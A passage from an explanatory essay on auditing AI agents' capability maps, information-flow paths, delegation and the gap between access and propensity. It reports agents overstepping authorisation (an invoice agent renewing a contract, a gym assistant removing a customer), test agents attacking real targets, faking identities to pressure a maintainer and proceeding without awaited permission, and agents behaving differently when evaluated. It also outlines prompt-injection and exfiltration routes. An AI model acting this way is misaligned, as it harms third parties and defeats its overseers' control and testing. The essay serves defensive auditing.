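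Other components disappear before anyone can check them. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded three days later. Many were probably test deployments or programs on developers' laptops. Agents can also be short-lived, since a harness may start a sub-agent to look up one order and shut it down a minute later. An auditor can't examine every sub-agent, but she can examine the template the harness uses to create them, then check a sample of launches to see whether each sub-agent received exactly the tools and credentials in the template.

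### The evidence an auditor needs

To check whether the support agent's map is accurate, an auditor first has to find the agent's tools without relying on the map. The auditor can start by searching for configuration files, but MCP has no standard name for them. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the projects that configure their servers in files, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

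A configuration entry may also fail to identify the software it refers to. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) collected 9,200 such entries from public projects and could match only 5,975 to a known server project. The auditor therefore needs several sources. For the support agent, she could use the harness's settings, the tool lists that running servers return, the credentials in the identity system and the network's connection records.

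Anyone checking a capability map should keep the results from each source separate until they have compared them. Tounoussi and colleagues do this in their dataset by labeling each tool record as coming from a directory or a live server. They also warn that a missing record doesn't establish that a server lacks a tool, because the connection or request may have failed.

Each difference between the sources then needs an explanation. For the support agent, the auditor might find these:

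| Difference | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's settings include `run_script`, but the map does not | Somebody forgot the tool | Remove the tool, or review it and add a row |
| The map lists `search_cases` 3.0, but the server reports 3.1 | The supplier updated it | Compare the code and definitions of the two versions |
| The map has no data access for `send_email`, but its input format accepts a file path | Somebody copied the supplier's description | Try to attach a harmless file from another folder |
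| `fetch_url` has contacted an address inside the firm's network | A customer sent a link to it | Find the request and check whether the page opened |

The auditor should record every difference and how she resolved it. If the seller just corrects the map, later readers can't tell that four of its entries were once wrong, and knowing that would help them decide how far to trust the rest.

Code review and observed runs can then test the entries on which the sources agree, since all the sources may repeat the same mistake. Code review is better for rare conditions. If the £200 limit doesn't apply to orders from before 2024, a reviewer may notice the exception in the code, whereas a tester would find it only by happening to choose an old order. Runs are better for anything that depends on the installation, such as which internal pages `fetch_url` can open. Testers should record files and connections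 as well as responses, because a tool can return the right answer and do something else at the same time.

For `issue_refund`, the auditor would read the code that enforces the limit and then attempt refunds of £200 and £201. If the supplier won't release the code, she can report only that the limit held in the cases she tried.

This evidence applies to particular versions, so the auditor has to identify them exactly. A label such as "latest" is not enough, because the software it refers to can change. For software that the firm runs itself, she can record the package version, the lockfile and a hash of the installed files. She should also record a hash of each tool's definition, the rights attached to each credential, the model version and the date.

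An assessor can record a hosted tool's address, its definition and its responses to a set of test requests, but she cannot prevent the code behind it from changing. The supplier would have to give her an identifier for the running version and agree to announce changes. Otherwise, she may know that the entry for `search_cases` was accurate on the afternoon she tested it, but she would have to rely on the supplier, who alone knows whether it was still accurate the next day.

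## How listed permissions combine into larger effects

The support agent's map can be accurate on the day the auditor signs it and still leave out the largest effects the agent can have, because each row describes a single call. The agent makes many calls, uses the result of one in the next, and writes to people and programs that have permissions of their own.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a computer's password file, but Bob does not. Alice also has permission to talk to Bob, and if she sends him copies of the file, he has authority to read it without having permission.

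Bob's authority depends on how permissions are arranged, which a map can list, and on how Alice behaves, which a map leaves out. The arrangement alone still supports a cautious answer. If no chain of permissions connects Bob to the file, we can reliably conclude that he has no authority over it. If there is a chain, he may have authority over the file, and ruling that out requires knowing how the parties on the chain behave.

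Suppose the support agent has no permission to redirect parcels, but the warehouse staff change a delivery address whenever they get a request from the support mailbox. Because the agent can send email from that mailbox, it has authority to redirect parcels, although parcels appear nowhere on its map. If the warehouse starts phoning customers to confirm each change, the agent loses this authority while its permissions and its map stay the same.

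Outsiders can also change what the agent may do. If the firm limits `send_email` to customers with an open case, a stranger can become a permitted recipient by opening a case. This requires no permission in the firm's systems, and the map's entry stays correct. When an entry names a group, the map should also state who can join it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, so the debugging output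 replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when somebody wrote it and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler an extra permission. The compiler ran with authority from both the company and the user, and could not specify which authority it was using for a particular file.

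The support agent is in the same position, because it uses the firm's database login to carry out customers' requests. If a customer asks about the orders for somebody else's email address, the database returns them because the login is valid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example, in which an agent that installs software updates can write to files across company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

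Hardy's remedy was to combine the name of a thing with the right to use it in a single reference, called a capability (a third meaning of the word). A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't supply one for the billing file without having it. For the support agent, the case system could check a customer's identity and issue a token that gives access only to that customer's records. The harness would attach the token to every query, and the database would reject requests for anyone else's orders, whatever text had led the model to make them.

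This works only if the agent gives up its general database login, because otherwise it still has authority from two sources. Tymshare first tried to keep both sources and added a command for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two.

### Limits on single calls

A £200 cap on each refund still allows the agent to make fifty refunds of £200, or £10,000 in total. Every call is within its limit, and the map is accurate. `query_customers` returns one customer at a time, but 2,000 calls return 2,000 customers. If the firm requires approval for refunds above £100, the agent can pay £180 without approval as two refunds of £90.

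A system can enforce a limit on one call by checking that call alone, but to enforce a cumulative limit it needs a record of earlier calls. The firm also has to choose what to add up, such as refunds per day or per customer. The agent makes about 9,000 refunds a quarter, or 100 a day. If they average £38, the price of the kettle, the daily total is £3,800. A daily limit of £5,000 would cover a normal day and leave about £1,200 that an attacker could take. A limit of £200 per customer per month would stop one customer from collecting fifty refunds, but someone with fifty accounts could still collect them.

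An attacker who uses up the daily limit by ten in the morning stops refunds for everyone else for the rest of the day, so reaching the limit should alert a person as well as block the next call. The payment service should do the counting. If the firm runs several copies of the harness and each has its own counter, the real limit is several times the stated one.

### Drawing the flows as a graph

An auditor can't examine every combination of calls one by one. With six tools, the number of call sequences of one to five steps is

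6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ = 9,330,

before she counts the arguments, and a single argument such as the text of an email has practically unlimited values. A graph lets her ask where information can go without listing the sequences:

1. Draw a node for each data source, tool and destination, and one for the model's context, meaning the text the model receives.
2. Draw an arrow wherever a tool can carry information from one node to another.
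3. Mark the sensitive sources and the destinations outside the firm.
4. Search for paths from a marked source to a marked destination.

On the support agent's original map, before any limit on recipients, the tools allow these flows:

| Tool | Into the model's context | Out of the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Customers' messages | None |
| `search_cases` | Past cases and staff notes | Search text, to the case system |
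| `query_customers` | Customer records | Order number or email address, to the database |
| `fetch_url` | Web pages | The web address, to any web server |
| `send_email` | Delivery notice | Any text, to any email address |
| `issue_refund` | Confirmation | Order and amount, to the payment service |

The agent can read three sensitive sources (the mailbox, the past cases and the customer database) and has two ways to send free text outside (`fetch_url` and `send_email`). That makes six routes, each two calls long, or nine if the refund call also carries a note the recipient can read. A seventh tool would add a few arrows to the graph but raise the number of sequences to 19,607.

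The auditor can use the same graph to look for prompt injection by searching for paths from untrusted sources, such as the mailbox, to actions such as refunds. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) also treats MCP server security as a two-way problem. Its analyser traces a caller's arguments to sensitive operations and what comes back through the tool's response.

Some paths continue after a session ends. Even if the firm starts every case with an empty context, a later session can use `search_cases` to find the agent's earlier replies, provided the case system saves them. The graph therefore needs an arrow into each place that stores text and another out of it.

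Bishop and Snyder worked out the rules for this kind of search in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). They distinguish gaining the right to read a file from gaining its contents. For example, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox he shares with Baker, perhaps thinking that only Baker will see it. Abel has the right to take Baker's permissions, so he takes the one for the mailbox and reads the copy without ever gaining permission to read the original file.

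Four rules describe how contents can move to a reader:

| Rule | How information moves |
|---|---|
| Post | One party writes to a shared place and another reads from it |
| Pass | A go-between reads from a source and writes to the recipient |
| Spy | One party reads from another, who reads from the source |
| Find | One party writes to another, who writes to the recipient |

The support agent performs a pass when it reads a customer record and emails it to a stranger. If a later session reads a reply in the case archive, the transfer is a post. Bishop and Snyder proved exactly which graphs allow a transfer by these rules, and a program can check a pair of nodes in time proportional to the size of the graph. They also showed that two adjacent passive stores block a path, because neither can move the data. The auditor can therefore look for the active program on each route and check what limits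 it.

### Why the search overstates reach

An arrow in an information-flow graph shows that some information can pass, but not how much or what kind. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) predicts from the descriptions of MCP tools whether outside content could reach the model through them, then checks the predictions by running the tools. It had judged an attack implausible for 35 tools, and 25 of these did have the predicted flow. A graph would include an arrow for each of the 25, even though those flows carried only metadata or text that the caller had supplied, so an attacker could not use them to deliver instructions.

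The graph also overstates what the agent can do because everything passes through the model's context. It shows the same path from the customer database to an outside address whether the agent looks up a customer and tells her that her parcel is late or sends her the whole database. The firm can't remove the path without stopping the agent's ordinary work.

Bishop and Snyder acknowledge that assuming perfect cooperation from everyone on the path is another source of overstatement. They suggest counting how many parties a transfer needs, since a larger group is harder to recruit. An attacker needs only the agent's cooperation to steal customer data by email, but redirecting a parcel also requires the cooperation of someone in the warehouse. The count helps an auditor decide which paths to examine first, but it isn't a probability.

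Tracking data flows gives a narrower answer. The system labels each piece of data on entry, keeps the label attached as the data moves, and checks the label before letting the data out. A customer's record might be labeled with her customer number, and `send_email` would accept only text labeled with the number of the customer named in the case.

In ordinary code, an analyst can follow a value from one variable to the next. This is much harder with a language model, because any word it outputs may depend on any word it received. Once the model has read two customers' records, a cautious tracking system has to label everything the model writes afterward as possibly derived from both. Designers usually handle this by keeping important values out of the model's control. If the harness takes the recipient from the case record and the refund amount from the order record, a hostile complaint can't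 change either, though it may still cause the model to propose the refund.

Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that consider only permissions for treating every program as hostile and so ignoring the programs that enforce security. For the support agent, the auditor can read the harness's code and rely on what it does. She has no comparable evidence about the model, so she should assume that it may propose any call, although this assumption does not establish how often it would do so.

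Even software that tracks flows through code needs a person to check its results. *Unsafe by Flow* covered 15,452 repositories of MCP servers and found 549 groups of candidate flows in 424 servers. Human reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, about a fifth of the flagged servers. They were looking for cases to disclose, so some unconfirmed flows may also be real weaknesses.

### When permissions can change

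The search above assumes that permissions stay fixed, but they can change while an agent is in use. A stranger becomes a permitted recipient by opening a case, and some agents can create sub-agents and give them credentials. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether an algorithm can decide in advance if such changes could ever give someone a right they should not have.

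The model represents a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command can change the table by entering or deleting rights and by creating or destroying subjects and objects. It may first test whether certain rights are present. At the support desk, one command might create a case and enter the right "receives email about this case" for the person who wrote in.

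A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could add that right to a cell that didn't have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether a table is unsafe for every system and starting table.

Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They represent each cell of the tape as a subject, and the symbol in the cell as a right that the subject has over itself. Ownership rights link each cell to the next. The commands copy the machine's moves, so one particular right can leak only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every table whether the right will leak.

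Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into this result, because it doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular system. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, although they considered such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the hardest cases probably take exponential time. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, neither in the proof of the general theorem.

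Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, studied the take-grant model, which has a fixed set of rules. A party can take rights from another party if it has a "take" right over it, and can give rights to another if it has a "grant" right over it. A party can also create new parties or objects and remove rights. An algorithm can decide whether a right can spread, and the time it needs is proportional to the size of the graph of parties, objects and rights.

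If two agents cooperate, permission to delegate in one direction can be enough to move rights in both. Suppose a support agent may grant permissions to a billing agent but may not take any from it. Bishop and Snyder show how the support agent can still obtain the billing agent's payment key. The support agent creates a shared folder and gives the billing agent permission to put credentials in it. The billing agent then puts its key there, and the support agent takes it out.

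If real deployments look more like the take-grant model, the general theorem may not matter much in practice. Li and Tripunitara argue in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* that it often doesn't. Under discretionary access control, users decide who may access the things they control. Li and Tripunitara say the undecidability of safety in these systems is a myth that comes from equating them with the much more general model of 1976. They give an algorithm for deciding safety in an early scheme by Graham and Denning, which covers several later schemes. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input's size. Sandhu (1991) likewise showed that the efficiently decidable cases of one general model include take-grant systems and a well-known model of multi-level security.

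This objection is correct for the support agent. Only administrators grant credentials, the agent can't create any, and customers become recipients under one simple rule. An auditor could work out every reachable permission in an afternoon, so undecidability doesn't justify a seller's skipping the analysis.

The objection is weaker for an agent that installs its own tools, writes its own access rules or creates sub-agents with new credentials. There may be no general method for checking such an agent. Its designers can avoid this problem by letting only an administrator or a small, fixed set of rules change permissions. But even a fast algorithm doesn't correct errors in the map, so it will return the wrong answer if the map omits `run_script`.

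### Tools that defeat listing

The `issue_refund` tool performs one operation, which a single row of a capability map can describe. A shell, which runs typed commands, can start any program on the machine, and a code-running tool can execute programs that nobody has written yet. For these tools, the row should list what the environment allows, meaning the files the account can open, the secrets it can read and the network addresses it can contact.

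These tools can also let an agent bypass limits in other rows. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outgoing connections can bypass higher-level controls. Suppose the £200 cap is in the code of `issue_refund` and the payment key is in a file on the same machine. An agent with a shell can read the key and ask the payment service directly for a £5,000 refund. If the payment service itself enforces the cap, the request fails. OpenAI therefore advises firms to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

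Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on a Unix computer to show how an open-ended program can be made safer. The command `cp` receives two file names, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. `cat` can make the same copy with access to only the two files, because the user's shell opens them first and passes them to it. A firm that wants its agent to analyse a spreadsheet of late parcels could similarly run the code tool in an empty container with no network connection and give it only that file, which would let the map describe the tool completely.

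How much an agent can do with a browser depends mostly on the browser's logins. `fetch_url` can only request a page, but a browser can fill in forms and press buttons. If the browser runs with a support manager's open sessions, the agent can do whatever she can do in the case system, the staff rota and the online shop. The capability map should therefore list the sessions as well as the browser.

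### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the firm adds a tool called `ask_billing_agent`, which passes a request in ordinary language to an agent that can change invoices. The tool only gives the support agent permission to send text, but the support agent's authority now includes every change the billing agent might make in response. The auditor therefore needs the billing agent's capability map too.

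The Australian Signals Directorate warns that trust can spread a failure from one agent to others. An attacker who takes over one agent can also affect any agent that fully trusts it. For example, a billing agent shouldn't accept a request just because a support agent sent it, since the request may have started with a stranger. The billing agent needs to know which customer and task the request is for.

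OpenAI describes a system in which each task gets a token tied to the person or system that started it and to the agent doing the work. The agent exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and action, and a sensitive action requires a new grant. These credentials need their own emergency plan, because stopping a task may not cancel a token that another service already has.

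Delegation can also defeat cumulative limits. If the support agent can start ten sub-agents, and each may refund £1,000 a day, they can refund £10,000 a day between them. The firm has to apply the limit to all of them together and limit how many can run.

Even if every agent is certified, the system they form when connected may not meet the same requirements. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) studies this problem in networks of individually accredited computers. Suppose one system has passed an assessment for keeping medical notes from general staff, and another for keeping staff records from the public. Keeping medical notes from the public would require a stricter assessment, which neither has passed. If a firm connects the two, an attacker can break the first to move the notes into the staff records, then break the second to publish them, without having to defeat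 a system that passed the stricter assessment. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding such paths, so an auditor could reasonably ask for a similar check whenever a firm connects two certified agents.

### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's August 2026 guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data, actions and destinations open to an agent. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the firm enforces its controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

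Suppose the firm removes `fetch_url` and limits lookups and emails to the customer named in the case, with the technical conditions that make those limits work. The payment service also stops after each £1,000 of refunds until a supervisor approves more, and allows no more than £5,000 a day. The measures might then change as follows:

| Measure | On the original map | With the new controls |
|---|---|---|
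| Reachable surface | All customer records, any email or web address, the payment service | One customer's records and email address at a time, the payment service |
| Effective blast radius | Theft of the customer database; a £200 refund on every order | Misleading emails to customers with open cases; £5,000 of refunds a day |
| Maximum completed effect | The same, because nobody has to approve anything | The same emails; £1,000 of refunds |

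On an ordinary day with £3,800 of refunds, the supervisor would make three decisions. That's much less work than approving each refund, and an attack would stop after £1,000 unless she approved more. But her decision is independent only if she sees more than the agent's own summary. OpenAI advises firms to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The emails would still go out without approval.

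The guide gives no formula for any of the measures, and no way to compare £1,000 with a misleading email. It also gives a second definition of the effective blast radius, as the "plausible scope and severity of harm" that remains, and two assessors may disagree about what is plausible. The measures are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a deployment than as scores.

### Evidence about combinations

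The auditor should ask for the flow graph, with its date and the tool versions, as well as the list of paths found. The seller should state what blocks each path it dismisses. The auditor can test a claim such as "the mail service rejects other recipients", but the path is still open if the only barrier is an instruction to the model. The seller should also record who can join each permitted group and which routes go through employees or other agents.

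For each action the agent can repeat, she needs to know the cumulative limit, the period it covers and which system keeps the count. She can test the daily refund limit in an account where no money moves. With a supervisor approving each £1,000, twenty-five refunds of £200 should succeed and the twenty-sixth should fail. She should then repeat the test with two sessions sending refunds at the same moment, because both calls may succeed if they read the total before either has updated it. She should run the test a third time with sub-agents if the harness can create them.

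OpenAI says that tests of combinations should be "first-class security tests". The graph shows which combinations to test. For the original support agent, the auditor could add an invented customer with an unusual name to the database, the mailbox and the past cases, then try to send that name out by each of the six routes. She should check for it at an email account and a web server that she controls, because the agent's report may be wrong. She should also try the name spelled backwards or split across several emails, since a filter for the exact name would miss both. When the firm adds a tool, she can search the graph again and test the new paths.

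These tests should use a script in place of the model to submit the calls directly to the harness. If the auditor uses the real model and it doesn't try to send the record, she still doesn't know whether anything else would have stopped the email.

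## Being able to act and being likely to act

A script that submits calls in place of the model shows which calls the harness and the services would stop, but not how often the model would propose them. A seller who says that an agent cannot overpay a refund therefore needs different evidence from one who says that it rarely will. Four notions keep such claims apart:

- Access: the agent has the tool, credential and connection that an action needs.
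- Skill: the agent would succeed at the action if it tried.
- Authorisation: somebody entitled to do so has given the agent a task that includes the action.
- Propensity: how likely the agent is to take the action under stated conditions.

A capability map establishes only what an agent has access to. For example, a support agent has access to issue a £200 refund for a £38 kettle if the payment service accepts any refund up to £200. The agent also has the skill, since the call needs only an order number and an amount, but the firm has not authorised such a refund. Learning the agent's propensity to issue one requires watching it handle complaints.

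### Skill and affordances

A model may be able to do something it never does, so its past behavior alone doesn't define its capabilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) separates generic claims, such as "Jian can hit a home run", from specific ones, such as "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". A high score on a test of database commands supports a generic claim about a model. The claim that the support agent can wipe the firm's customer table tonight is specific, and its truth also depends on what the agent's login permits.

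Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), describe how skill and access combine. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it affect the world, such as an internet connection. A capability map is mostly a list of affordances. They then define three sets of things a system could do:

| Term | What it covers | Example for the support agent |
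|---|---|---|
| Absolute capabilities | Everything the system could do, given any affordances at all | Delete the customer table, if it had an administrator's login |
| Contextual capabilities | What it could do now, with the affordances it has | Refund £200 on an order |
| Reachable capabilities | What it could do with its present affordances and any others it could obtain from there | Delete the table after persuading the data team to give it that login |

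In their own example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers may still reach the answer if it can browse to a calculator.

A new tool leaves the absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarges the other two sets. A better model enlarges the absolute capabilities and may enlarge the other two without any change to the map. Sharkey and colleagues also count prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system, because a model can learn from them while it works. If the firm pastes the payment service's technical manual into the support agent's instructions, the agent may gain a skill even though it has the same six tools.

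Reachable capabilities are the hardest to bound. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can act only through a terminal researchers use to talk to it. The system manipulates the researchers into connecting it to the internet. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise advises planners to account for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. For the support agent, the data team's willingness to give out logins by email matters more than any row of the capability map.

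### Two agents that went beyond their tasks

In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription. It has the access and skill to do this but not the authorisation, because its task was to process invoices and a renewal commits the firm to a contract. OpenAI says an employee would recognise the new commitment and ask a manager, while a conventional program would stop because a renewal matches none of its rules. The agent may instead infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment.

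The rules that limit what the conventional program can do also describe what the firm wants it to do, so its access list is a fair guide to its task. But an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and some steps that help with the goal lie outside the task. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's rights to what the task requires and requiring independent approval for new commitments. For instance, the payment system could accept only payments that match an existing purchase order.

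ABC News reported the gym-booking case as a real event on 10 August, prompting a notice from Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ASD (2026) recounts that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. ASD connects the case with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. An earlier guide by ASD and its partner agencies gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

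The user's approval would not have been enough to authorise the removal, because only the gym may decide who stays on its waiting list. An auditor therefore has to ask who was entitled to authorise an action as well as whether somebody did. The gym also had a rule about how early people could book, but its system evidently did not enforce it against this assistant.

| Action | Access | Skill | Authorised | Propensity |
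|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent renews the subscription | Yes | Yes | No | OpenAI supposes an attempt |
| Gym assistant removes another customer | Yes | Yes | No | It happened once, so the rate is unknown |
| Support agent refunds £38 for a cracked £38 kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes | High, if the agent works as intended |
| Support agent refunds £200 for the same kettle | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown without tests |
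| Support agent deletes the customer table | No, with a read-only login | Probably | No | Unimportant while the login stays read-only |

### The same access, different conduct

The example of two shops whose agents had identical maps but different refund records was invented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published real results that suggest the same conclusion.

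AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a simulated network, called a cyber range, and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, the agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

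| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The runs all had internet access and disabled filters, but the comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol has other problems. AISI used two ranges and doesn't report how each model's runs were divided between them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which may have led it to go outside that scope. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The estimate that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time assumes independence, so it deserves little weight. AISI adds that most of the actions came from one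 sustained line of activity. The results suggest that the two models differ, but they don't establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely as Sol to misbehave.

Mythos 5 had an open internet connection in all 43 runs, and in 34 of them it did nothing that AISI counted as unsanctioned. The entry "internet access: open" in a capability map would have been accurate for every run, so it could not distinguish those 34 from the other nine.

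Authorisation was also partly unclear in these runs. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but OpenAI notes that the prompt didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. An auditor who wants to measure how often an agent breaks a rule must first tell the agent the rule.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also built a test of whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, Sol without its production safeguards did so 48.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for Astra. But in September 2026 AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations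 more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because ordinary coding tasks, impossible tasks and an attack exercise present different temptations, and a model can do well in two and badly in the third. The AISI finding shows a difference in disposition only if each model had the same tools, prompt and time, which a buyer should confirm before relying on it. A certification claim such as "Astra stays within its scope more reliably than Sol" is incomplete without the conditions under which it holds.

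Socket, a software-security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's own documentation also describes outside evaluations in which Astra sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without receiving it. An approval step that relies on the agent to wait for an answer therefore depends on what the agent is likely to do, whereas a payment service that holds the refund until a supervisor responds limits what the agent is able to do.

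### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an auditor sends the support agent 300 staged complaints, each of which calls for one refund, and finds no refund above the price paid. Let *p* be the chance that the agent overpays on any one complaint. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

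(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The bound is about 1%. For *n* clean trials, it is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A 1% failure rate would mean about 90 failures in the 9,000 refunds that the agent makes each quarter.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
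| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean trials at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time. An agent that overpays on one complaint in 200 has a 22% chance of a clean set, and one that overpays on one in 1,000 has a 74% chance. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

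The calculation requires the number of trials. A reported rate of 0.0% could come from 30 trials or 30,000, and the corresponding bounds differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. Comparisons between models also require the counts. "Half as many flags" could mean two against four, which could easily be chance, or 200 against 400, a difference that would almost never arise by chance if the tasks were independent.

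In practice, the trials are often not independent. If the auditor writes 30 complaints and has a program reword each of them ten times, she has 300 results, but the agent may treat all ten versions of a complaint alike. In the extreme case, the 300 results give her no more information than 30 independent trials would, and the bound is 9.5%.

A clean result can also be misleading if the seller tried many versions of the agent. Suppose the seller tries twenty versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 1%. The chance that at least one version gets through 300 trials without a failure is about 63%. If the seller shows the auditor only that version's results, they will look like strong evidence of a lower failure rate, even though that version is no better than the other nineteen. The auditor should ask for the results of every trial the seller ran, or run new trials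 on the final version.

### When the bound fails

**Different conditions.** The bound applies to the mixture of cases in the test. Half the shop's orders contain several items, so if all 300 staged complaints concerned single items, the failure rate in use would be

*p*(use) = 0.5 × *p*(single) + 0.5 × *p*(several).

The trials bound *p*(single) at 1%, but *p*(several) could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the overall upper bound is 50.5%. This is why Sharkey and colleagues expect propensities to be much harder to test than capabilities. One success in any setting proves a capability, while evidence about a propensity has to come from all the possible settings, or at least a representative sample of them, and there are very many.

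A short test can also miss behaviour that appears only in long use. Anthropic reviewed its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before wider internal use as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main safeguard. Similarly, testing the support agent on 300 separate complaints reveals little about how it will respond to a customer who writes forty times about one order.

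Random sampling assumes that nobody chooses cases to make the agent fail, but an attacker does. If only one hostile wording in 10,000 persuades the agent to overpay, an auditor will probably never see it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every message. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how large this effect can be by adapting attacks to published defences that had looked nearly perfect.

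Persistence helps an attacker even if he learns nothing between attempts. If each hostile message has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. So an attacker who can send 300 messages is likely to succeed at a failure rate that an auditor could barely detect with 300 trials. Tests against skilled attackers are still worth running, because a successful attack proves a weakness. If every attack fails, the auditor can report how much time and skill the attackers had, which is less informative than a bound on the failure rate.

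**Behaviour under test.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. If the support agent overpays only when nothing suggests a test, 30,000 staged complaints will show no overpayments, just as 300 would. The larger test will give a tighter bound on how often the agent overpays during tests, but not on how often it overpays in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of evaluation limits what its results for Astra show about other settings.

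It is also hard to tell what a model believed about its situation. AISI could not establish when the agent in its incident understood that it was acting on the real world. Anthropic examined four incidents in which evaluators had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude acted on real targets in those runs, but its conduct is poor evidence of how it would act towards targets it had been told were real.

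An auditor can reduce this problem by copying real complaints closely and sending them through the ordinary mailbox. She can also send matched complaints with and without signs of a test, such as an order number ending in 00000. A difference in the agent's conduct would show that the clean trials are unreliable, but finding none wouldn't rule out that the agent had responded to another sign she overlooked. Inspecting the model's internals might one day resolve the question, although Sharkey and colleagues judged the methods of 2023 inadequate for confident claims about behaviour outside a test. Comparing the trials with records of real runs is the most direct check.

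### Should a certificate cover only the surface?

These difficulties suggest a simpler policy. If nobody can bound an agent's conduct, a firm should restrict what the agent can do, and a certifier should attest only to those restrictions. Several sources support the first part. *The Loss of Control Playbook* focuses on affordances because people can act on them today, and because a system without email access can't email anyone, however well it writes emails. ASD tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and avoid broad access. Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and the disabled filters.

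One advantage of the policy is that the evidence required, as with the rule on stored card numbers, is a verified limit on access. That limit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so the seller can replace the model without repeating thousands of trials.

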